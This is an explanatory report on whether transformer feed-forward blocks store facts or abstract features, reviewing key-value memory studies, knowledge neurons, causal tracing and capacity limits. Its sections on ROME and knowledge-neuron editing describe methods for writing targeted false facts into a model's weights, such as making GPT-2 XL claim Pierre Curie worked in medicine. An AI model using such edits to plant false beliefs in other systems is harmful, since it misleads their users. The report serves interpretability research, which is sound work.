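# Do the feed-forward blocks of transformers store abstract features?

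## The feed-forward block and the question about it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of layers and then estimate which word comes next. Every layer contains a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP block), which does arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. A common view is that these blocks store abstract features, meaning general properties of a text that do not depend on its exact wording. In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) go further and write that the block now enacts what the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch called moral attention, a just and loving effort to see another person as they are. They describe this as "a silent reshaping of perception".

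### Inside a transformer layer

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The list of possible tokens usually has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). Each token has its own vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts so that tokens with similar uses end up with similar vectors. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model from Meta with 202,048 tokens on its list and 6,656 numbers in each vector.

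From then on the model keeps one running vector for every position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer changes it twice: the attention part of the layer reads it and adds something, and then the feed-forward block reads the result and adds something more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, set this out in two lines, which in words are:

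stream after attention = stream + attention(stream)

stream after the block = stream after attention + block(stream after attention)

(The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range.) Because each part only adds to the vector, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the parts added. This is convenient for researchers, who can separate out what a single block added.

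Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the available positions and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from them. In today's language models, the available positions are that position and the ones before it. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The two vectors differ after attention has added information from "river" in the first sentence and from "deposited" and "money" in the second.

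The feed-forward block processes each position's vector on its own and moves no information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes the block as applied to each position "separately and identically", with the same weights used every time. The block can still respond to context, but only to context that attention has already added to the vector. When "bank" follows "river", for example, the vector at "bank" already carries some information about "river" by the time the block processes it.

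### What the block computes

A feed-forward block consists of many small units, its neurons. Each neuron has a key, which is a vector that decides when the neuron fires, and a value, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when it does. It also has a bias, a single number that sets how easily it fires. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the whole block as a sum over these units. Leaving aside one constant vector that some models add at the end, the formula is:

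output = sum over neurons of activation(key · x + bias) × value

Here x is the vector the block reads at one position, and the dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds up the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The activation function then turns this score into a firing strength. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the activation function, the keys and values could be combined into a single matrix, and the arithmetic would not distinguish one neuron from another.

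The names "key" and "value" come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that the block works as a kind of memory. Some newer work, such as *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), instead uses "reader" and "writer", which don't imply that the block is a memory. Attention also has keys and values, but they are different vectors and serve a different purpose.

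A block with three neurons and vectors of two numbers illustrates the formula. Its input is x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Key | Bias | Key · x + bias | Activation (ReLU) | Value | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The contributions add up to (−1, 1). The block adds this to the stream, which goes from (2, 1) to (1, 2). Neuron 2 has by far the longest value vector but contributes nothing, because its score is below zero. On the input (2, 3), its score would be 1 and it would contribute (3, 0).

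### Gated neurons and the size of the blocks

Most current models use a slightly more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested blocks in which each neuron takes two dot products instead of one and multiplies them. In the version that caught on, SwiGLU, the formula becomes:

output = sum over neurons of Swish(gate · x) × (in · x) × value

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs, slightly below zero for mildly negative ones, and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A gated neuron in effect has two keys and one value, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls two reading vectors and one output vector.

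This change makes it harder to say what a neuron stands for, because a gated neuron can subtract its value as well as add it, while a ReLU neuron can only add its value or contribute nothing. For example, with x = (2, 1) again, gate vector (1, 0), in vector (0, −1) and value (0, 1), the gate score is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76, and the other score is −1. The neuron therefore writes (0, −1.76), which points in the opposite direction to its value. A mildly negative gate score can also flip the sign. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* compared what neurons' weights suggest with how the neurons respond on actual inputs, and found that the two diverge in gated models, especially in the early layers. Agreement rose to between 0.90 and 0.92 in every gated model once the analysis removed the contributions from positions where the gate was negative.

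It is not clear why gating helps. Shazeer cut the gated block's neurons by a third to keep the number of parameters equal, and still measured a slightly lower log-perplexity (a measure of error in predicting held-out text) with SwiGLU than with ReLU, 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. SwiGLU has nonetheless become the most widely used gated form in modern language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

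The blocks are wider than the stream. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 numbers and each block had 2,048 neurons, four times as many. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives a range of 3.5 to 4 times the stream's width for SwiGLU blocks, though some models fall below it. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 neurons per block, three times its stream width of 6,656. Its 52 layers have a little over a million of these neurons in total.

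The feed-forward blocks also hold most of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Barolo gives the usual share as about two thirds. In Muse Glimmer each neuron has three vectors of 6,656 numbers, so the blocks together hold 3 × 6,656 × 19,968 × 52, or about 20.7 billion parameters. That is 82% of the 25.16 billion in the model's layers and 70% of the 29.6 billion in the whole system, which includes an image encoder. The share within the layers is higher than two thirds mainly because Muse Glimmer uses fewer parameters for attention, where 32 heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share two sets of keys and values. If a language model keeps its knowledge in its weights, the feed-forward blocks are the obvious place to look because they hold most of those weights.

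In a dense model such as Muse Glimmer, every token passes through all of these neurons. Many other large models use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward block into separate sub-networks called experts. A small selector sends each token to a few of them, for example 8 out of 256. Each expert does the same arithmetic as a dense feed-forward block.

### Reading a vector in words

At the top of the stack, the model turns its final vector into a prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that output vector and the final vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

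Suppose the toy model above has only two words to choose from, "water" with output vector (1, 0) and "money" with output vector (0, 1). Before the block acts, the stream is (2, 1), so "water" scores 2 and "money" scores 1, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%. After the block acts, the stream is (1, 2) and the probabilities have swapped, because neuron 1 raised the score of "money" and neuron 3 lowered the score of "water".

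Vocabulary projection applies the same operation to vectors from the middle of the model. A researcher takes a neuron's value, or the stream after some layer, multiplies it by the output vectors and looks at which words score highest. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that boosts "press", "news" and "media" together. The method takes little compute and needs no labelled data, which explains much of its popularity.

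But vocabulary projection assumes that the numbers in a middle layer mean the same thing as the numbers at the top, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may hold less well inside the attention and feed-forward parts than in the residual stream. A simpler problem, which doesn't appear in the one-layer toy model, is that a neuron in layer 5 of 52 may write something that serves only to trigger a key in layer 20. Its value could then project to a meaningless jumble of words and still be important.

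### Running the model and training it

A forward pass is one run of the finished model on an input. During a forward pass, the stream changes at every layer and the activations differ from one input to the next, but the weights (all the keys, values and biases) stay fixed. In the toy example, the stream went from (2, 1) to (1, 2) while the table's keys, values and biases stayed the same. The weights also stay fixed throughout a long conversation. The model's behaviour can still change a great deal, because it produces its answer one token at a time and each new token joins the text that later positions can draw on.

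Training changes the weights. The model predicts the next token of existing text, a loss function measures how far off the prediction was, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the right answer in the toy example was "money", to which the model gave 73%, one step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the value of neuron 1 from (0, 1) to about (−0.03, 1.03) and that of neuron 3 from (−1, 0) to about (−1.03, 0.03). Their keys and biases also shift a little. Neuron 2 does not change because it did not fire and so did not contribute to the error. Given the same input again, the model will assign "money" a slightly higher probability. Real training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

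A word like "reshaping" can mean either that a fixed block changes the vector passing through it during a forward pass or that training changes the block itself. Bombaerts and colleagues place their sentence about the feed-forward block in a passage on learning, but the word "perception" would more naturally suggest the model processing a particular text.

### Finding a property and showing that the model uses it

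Much of the evidence about what is in a model comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as the topic of a sentence, from the model's vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the vector, but the model may not use it. For example, we could add a third number to the toy model's stream, which is 1 if the text is in capital letters and 0 if not, and put a zero in that place in every key, value and output vector. A probe could then read the property with perfect accuracy, but removing it would not change the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues write that "Decodability is not causality" and rate the causal strength of probing as weak. They class vocabulary projection as merely correlational.

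Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the model during a forward pass and observes the output. One intervention is ablation, which switches a part off. In the toy example, setting neuron 1's activation to zero makes the stream end at (1, 1) instead of (1, 2), so the probability of "money" falls from 73% to 50%. Switching off neuron 2 would change nothing on this input but might change a lot on an input where that neuron fires, so the result of an ablation depends on the inputs tested. Another intervention is patching, which takes an activation from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another.

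*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known case that went through both stages. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction in the vectors of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when texts in many languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received pictures of it. This activity could still have been a mere correlate. The team then held the activation at ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction clearly affects the output, but two reservations seem fair. The model never reaches such an activation on its own, and Zhang and colleagues list artefacts of this kind among the drawbacks of intervention. The result alone also doesn't show whether a feed-forward block or another part of the model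 writes that direction in ordinary use.

A large causal effect in a feed-forward block can have a simpler explanation than an abstract feature. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models using pairs of prompts that differed in an edited word, some about morality and others about non-moral norms. Patching the first feed-forward block at every position recovered 70 to 80% of the gap between the two prompts, in every model and every category. The paper's explanation is that the first block carries the identity of the edited word, and does so just as much when the word has nothing to do with morality.

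## What it means for a block to store something

In the plainest sense, a store has separate entries, each of which can be looked up, read and changed on its own. In a telephone directory, for example, each subscriber has a separate line. A reader can find the line by name and read the number, and the publisher can correct that number without changing the others. The entries must also stay fixed during use, as a block's weights do throughout a forward pass.

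A system can return the right answers without meeting these four conditions. The straight line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 4) returns 2 for an input of 1 and 4 for an input of 3, but it has no entry for either point. It has only two numbers, a slope of 1 and a height of 1 at zero, and both depend on both points. If we move the second point to (3, 6), the slope becomes 2 and the height becomes 0. The line still returns 2 for an input of 1, but it now returns 4 instead of 3 for an input of 2, even though we only wanted to change the output for 3. A feed-forward block could resemble the directory, the line, or something in between.

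### Keys that respond to patterns in text

The claim that these blocks are stores goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which started from a similarity between their arithmetic and that of an earlier type of network, the neural memory. A neural memory scores its input against a list of keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values paired with those keys. A feed-forward block does the same, except that its weights need not add up to one. If the block is a memory, each neuron is an entry whose contents researchers can check.

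The researchers used a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons in each block, or 65,536 in total, trained on over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, computed how strongly each fired at every position in the training text, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that made it fire most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern.

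The patterns changed with depth. In layers 1 to 9 most were shallow, and the sentence beginnings that activated a neuron often shared their last word. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 more of the patterns were semantic. One neuron in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows that had no obvious wording in common. A further test on 1,600 neurons supported this, since removing the last word of the text affected the neurons less in the upper layers.

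Some keys respond to more than one meaning. Most of the 25 sentence beginnings for one neuron in layer 5 end in "press", but they describe both video game players pressing a button and people talking to the press. The method also shows only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. On new text, between 10 and 50% of a block's neurons were active at a time. A neuron that fires at a tenth of all positions would fire about ten million times in the training text, and the annotators saw only 25 of those cases.

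The paper also tested whether a neuron's value predicts the word that follows its pattern, by comparing the word that each neuron's value promotes most with the word that came next in the neuron's top sentence. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low.

The strongest evidence against a simple lookup is that, in every layer, for at least 68% of the 4,000 texts tested, the top word in the block's total output was not the top word for any single neuron. When a neuron's top word did match the output's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. The researchers suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. For most inputs, though, the block is unlike a directory, because each input selects hundreds of entries and the output is a blend of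 them.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used vocabulary projection to list the 30 words promoted most by each of 160 values from the same 16-layer model and 120 from the small version of GPT-2. Annotators searched each list for groups of at least four related words. One GPT-2 value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". The groups contained 55.1% of the listed words for the 16-layer model and 37% for GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread.

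So the values are partly readable, but the block's total output is harder to read. Leaving aside punctuation and very common words, only 11.8% of the top words for GPT-2's block outputs fitted a group, compared with 36.7% for single values. We can still learn something about what a value does from its words. When Geva and colleagues strengthened ten chosen values in GPT-2, the toxicity of the text it produced fell by almost half.

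### Whether the form alone proves anything

One objection to the key-value reading is that it would fit any network of this shape. A block can be written as a sum over neurons even before training, when the keys and values are random numbers and the model has learned nothing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) otherwise supports the idea of a memory, but it points out that any linear operation can work as a key-value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) repeats the point and applies the same fact-editing method to linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

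A recent theorem makes the objection stronger. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that a block can be rewritten exactly as a memory of example inputs and their outputs. Write φ(x) for the list of the block's activations on input x, and B for the matrix of its values, so that the output is Bφ(x). Now take a set of examples x₁ to x_F with outputs y₁ to y_F, and let S be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples. The memory's answer to a new input z is:

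answer = average over examples of yᵢ × (φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z))

The bracket measures how similar the new input is to a stored one. Since each yᵢ equals Bφ(xᵢ), the average is B S S⁻¹ φ(z) = Bφ(z), the block's ordinary output. The proof requires only that S have an inverse, which takes at least as many examples as the block has neurons and enough variety among them. Any examples that meet these conditions work, so we could describe the same block as a memory of sentences about cooking or about law. We could also describe a block with random weights this way.

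The reply is that training gives the keys and values contents that random ones lack. For the values, this is supported by the comparison with random vectors in Geva and colleagues and by the 3.5% rate of matches with the next word. The evidence about keys is weaker because the annotators had no random keys to compare with. Similar texts have similar vectors inside a model, so even a random direction would probably pick out sentences that resemble one another. Meaningful contents would show that the entries are readable to some extent, but not that they are separate or that anyone can change one without affecting the others.

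### Single neurons and single facts

Facts make a good test case because questions about them have definite right answers and researchers can word each question in several ways. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) searched for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. The study used 27,738 facts, such as the one that completes "The capital of Ireland is __", and about nine wordings for each type of fact.

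Their method gives every neuron a score for each wording of a fact. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Apart from rounding, the score is the probability with the neuron at its normal level minus the probability with it at zero. The researchers kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across wordings, an average of 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only because they fired strongly had almost no effect.

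These figures are less striking than they look. The researchers adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the average of about four neurons per fact is not a finding. The score already measures the effect of switching off a neuron, so a drop in probability is expected when the highest-scoring neurons are switched off.

Two other results are stronger evidence. Two facts of different types shared 0.09 neurons on average, while two facts of the same type shared 1.23. The neurons also responded to new text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Dublin had an activation of 6.36 on a sentence describing it as the capital of Ireland and 1.27 on one describing it as an "iconic destination".

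Dai and colleagues also tried to change the entries. To replace one answer with another, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the values of the chosen neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Erasing a whole type of fact worked better. When they zeroed the 20 values most involved in places of birth, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 107% on places of birth and by 1% on other facts. Doing the same for places of work raised it by 141% on those facts and by 10% on others. A small group of neurons therefore seems to matter a great deal for a type of fact.

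*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. The researchers found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect how often words occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

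Niu and colleagues also found that switching the neurons off shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for the neuron method, depending on the model and data. They describe the neurons as places where information is concentrated, and attribute the final output to the rest of the model. This seems right, and it means a neuron is a poor candidate for a separate entry.

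### Editing a pattern instead of a neuron

An entry does not have to be a neuron. Meng and colleagues treated each fact as belonging to a pattern of activity across a whole block, and had much more success in changing facts.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first uses causal tracing to find where in the model a fact comes into play. This method runs the model three times. In the first run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, random noise corrupts the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the right answer usually becomes much less likely. The third run repeats the second but restores one internal vector from the first. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information needed for the prediction.

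Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the place where the model gives its answer.

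They then built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test this. It treats the block's second matrix, which holds the values of all the neurons, as the memory. The key is now the pattern of activations across the whole block at the end of the subject's name, averaged over 50 different lead-ins. The method searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. It then changes the matrix:

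new matrix = old matrix + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

In this formula, k is the key, and Λ is a vector scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly the desired output for k. C summarises the activation patterns that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text, and the method uses it to find the change that disturbs other patterns least.

When a matrix has to map more keys than it has input dimensions, changing the output for one key will sometimes unavoidably disturb the output for another. For example, the output for the key (1, 1) is always the sum of the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so changing the output for (1, 0) also changes at least one of the other two.

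In practice the disturbance was small. Meng and colleagues tested edits on thousands of false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means training a single layer further on the new statement.

| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same, with other wordings | Similar subjects keep their answer |
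|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The neuron method changed almost nothing, fine-tuning damaged the answers for similar subjects, and ROME avoided both problems. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. This comes closer than any other evidence from ordinary models to showing that a block's contents can be changed one at a time.

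The edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when prompted for Seattle's landmark, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a block stores facts the way a telephone directory stores numbers, an edit should work best at the place where the fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The study traced each fact to the layers where it seemed to matter, then used the editing method ROME to change it at various layers.

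Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual place for an edit, facts that traced strongly to that layer were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers outside the range normally edited, but edits inside that range still changed them. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

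This seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues, who found that edits worked best in roughly the layers identified by tracing. But they compared averages over many facts. Tracing effects and editing success can both be highest in the middle layers on average, even if the location traced for a particular fact doesn't predict where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too different, since tracing restores an old fact and editing inserts a new one. So they tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. At best, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, and that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

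The finding considerably weakens the argument from editing. A successful edit shows that a block can be made to produce a new answer, but the old answer may have come from somewhere else and may still be stored there. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where information appears during a forward pass, but this doesn't establish where to change the weights.

Niu and colleagues asked whether ROME changes facts. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". Given "Rome is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Italy". After they edited the model to answer that a lawyer, not a dentist, should treat a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They concluded that the blocks hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

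The failure to work in reverse does not seem to rule out storage, since a phone directory is a store even though it is no help to someone who has only the number. The failure with synonyms is more serious. If an edit for "toothache" does not carry over to "tooth pain", the address depends more on the word than on its meaning. The block could still be a store, but it would store associations between expressions, which is less than most people mean by knowledge.

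*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, reports that changing a block's keys is generally more effective than changing its values. This also fits the directory poorly. We would expect changing the values to work better, because we correct a directory entry by changing the number and leaving the name alone.

### How much a model can hold

Capacity experiments measure how much factual information a model can reproduce in total, without having to locate where it is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found a limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Answering a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit, and answering one with 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate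 is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. The limit stayed the same when they stored each parameter in only 8 bits.

This rate makes it unlikely that models use one neuron, or a few, for each fact. A neuron in Muse Glimmer, the Meta model described earlier, has 19,968 parameters. At 2 bits each, those parameters could store almost 4,000 ten-bit facts. A model with a separate neuron for each fact would leave nearly all of its capacity unused, so in a model close to the limit, many facts must share the same neurons. Sharing makes the condition of separate entries harder to meet and makes one fact harder to change alone.

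The capacity figure covers all of a model's parameters, including those used for attention, so it does not show that the facts are in the feed-forward blocks. Jia and colleagues describe two rival hypotheses, one that these blocks store knowledge and another that attention plays the larger role. They also report experiments in which researchers cut off one type of component at a time. The early feed-forward blocks mainly added information about the subject, and attention in the upper layers mainly extracted the answer. If so, recalling a fact requires both the feed-forward blocks and attention.

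Removing blocks shows how much a model depends on them, but not what it depends on them for. In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) removed the feed-forward block from one layer at a time in an ordinary model. Perplexity rose more when the layer was near either end of the stack than when it was in the middle. Reducing the contribution of all the blocks together also harmed the model. But perplexity measures prediction in general, and a model can predict badly because it has lost facts or because later layers no longer receive the kind of input they need.

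### Blocks built to store facts

Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by building a block whose contents they know. Garcia and colleagues did this with a very old idea, the Hebbian memory. To store a set of pairs, it multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results in one matrix:

matrix = sum over facts of value × keyᵀ

Suppose the matrix stores two facts with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matrix by the first key gives the first value plus 0.6 times the second, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. The unwanted part is called cross-talk, and with many facts it can obscure the correct value.

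A gated feed-forward block can reduce the cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues filled the two sets of reading vectors with random numbers and multiplied their results together, which in effect squares the overlap between keys. In the example, the cross-talk falls from 0.6 to about 0.36, and an overlap of 0.1 would fall to 0.01. A formula then gives the values without any training. If the keys and values point in evenly spread directions, storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F. No method can do better, because storing each fact means specifying one of F answers, which takes log F bits.

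An improved version of the construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction, but still 6 to 10 times more than a block trained on the same facts by gradient descent. Inside a transformer, the block also has to tolerate imprecise keys, because attention passes it a noisy version of the subject. The model answered reliably only when the right value scored clearly higher than the others.

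These blocks are addressable and readable, since a key goes in and the right value comes out. But individual neurons don't hold separate entries, because their reading vectors are random and every fact is spread over all of them. To change one fact by the formula, we would multiply the difference between its new and old values by the key's activation pattern, then add the result to the value vectors of all the neurons that fire for that key, much as a ROME edit does. So a block can store facts very well even if none of its neurons stands for anything, and we don't need neurons that stand for something to explain why a model recalls facts.

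Garcia and colleagues also tested editing facts by replacing a whole block. They trained a one-layer transformer to recall who wrote which books, using a block that held those facts, and then swapped in a block that held a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, this scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether the edits worked and left other facts alone, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. This shows that the facts were in the block, because the rest of the model worked with the new one without further training. The result comes from a one-layer model with a block made for the purpose, and it may not carry over to large models, where dozens of blocks contribute to each answer.

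### A model with a lookup table

MemoryLLM, a design from Apple, goes further and turns a language model's feed-forward blocks into a lookup by token. Each block takes only the token's starting vector as input, instead of the residual stream. The blocks therefore make the same contribution for the word "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money, and only attention can account for the difference.

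The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a block can receive only 128,256 different inputs. Jaiswal and colleagues can compute all the outputs in advance and put them in a table with one row per token. This table meets all four conditions because each row is separate, has the token's number as its address, can be read without running the model, and can be changed without affecting any other row.

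The network that produces the table meets them less neatly. In the version with about 1.2 billion parameters, the table would contain about 6.3 billion numbers (128,256 tokens × 24 layers × 2,048 numbers), while the blocks that generate it have about 0.8 billion parameters. The rows therefore cannot all be independent, and tokens must share neurons. Jaiswal and colleagues found that related tokens share neurons the most. When they grouped tokens by the neurons each token used, punctuation marks, personal names and places formed separate clusters. A change to a neuron's weights would affect every token that uses it.

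MemoryLLM also shows that a model performs worse when its blocks cannot read the context. With 737 million parameters and the same training, an ordinary model reached a perplexity of 19.7 on web text, while MemoryLLM reached 22.1 (lower is better). When the researchers let three eighths of each block's parameters read the residual stream again, performance came close to that of an ordinary model.

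So the blocks of ordinary models do more than look up individual tokens. They could still be looking up combinations of tokens, such as a phrase or a person's full name, because attention has already combined them before the block reads them. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the blocks that mattered acted at the last token of the subject's name, where such a combination would be available. The comparison cannot show whether the blocks look up these combinations or compute their output without a lookup.

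Jaiswal and colleagues also weakened the blocks to see which tasks depend on them. With the blocks at half strength, MemoryLLM's score fell by 70% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage and by 39% on easy science questions, both of which they class as recall. On four tests that they class as reasoning, it fell by between 1 and 11%. They conclude that the blocks matter more for recall than for reasoning.

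The conclusion is plausible, but the tests do not separate recall from reasoning well. Predicting the last word of a passage depends a good deal on the passage itself. One reasoning test offers two answers to each question, and the model at full strength scored only 52%, so its score had little room to fall before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. A test of everyday physical reasoning is better evidence, since the score started at 70% and fell only to 68%. However, the blocks in this model do not take the context as input. It would not be surprising if such blocks were more useful for recall than for reasoning, and ordinary blocks could well differ.

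### Storing a fact and storing a feature

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts, while the claim at issue concerns abstract features. A fact in these experiments links one particular thing to another, such as Ireland to Dublin. A feature is a property that the model represents and uses, such as being plural, and it can apply to many texts. A block's weights could hold a way of detecting the feature and a direction to write when the feature is present. The feature itself is active only while the model processes a text that has it.

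A block can store facts without adding any abstract features. Garcia and colleagues' construction works for any pairing of keys and values, even an arbitrary one. Any meaning the keys and values have comes from the vectors supplied to the block, and the block only links them. Similarly, a ROME edit uses the model's existing representation of Pierre Curie as the key. Evidence that the block stores the link is not evidence that it produced the representation.

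Conversely, a neuron could respond to plural words in general and promote them in its output without linking any two particular things. The plural neuron that Niu and colleagues found nearly fits this description, but it also responds to words like "scattered". They used the same search method that Dai and colleagues had used for facts, and it located grammar about as precisely as facts, in the same upper layers of BERT. We therefore cannot tell from a few influential neurons whether a block contains abstract features or links between particular things.

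The condition that entries be changeable one at a time also means something different for facts and for features. A wide effect that would count as damage in a test of facts can be a sign of success in a test of features. An edit to the stored capital of Ireland should not change the stored capital of France. An edit to a feature for plurals should affect every plural word, including words that were not used to find the feature, without affecting unrelated properties such as tense.

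## What a feature is and whether neurons are features

Researchers broadly agree that a feature is a property that a model represents and uses, but they interpret this differently. Some mean a property that people can recognise and name, such as a text being in Korean. Others mean a direction in the model's vector space, so that a vector extending further in that direction has more of the property. Still others mean any distinction that the model's computation relies on, whether or not people can name it. A feed-forward block can contain features in one of these senses but not in another.

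### Where the definitions come apart

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found problems with several definitions of a feature. Requiring that people be able to understand a feature would exclude an unfamiliar chemical structure that a system such as AlphaFold might use to predict how proteins fold. Counting any function of the input would include too much, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition is also awkward for this report because it concerns neurons in some larger model and leaves open what the neurons in an actual model respond to.

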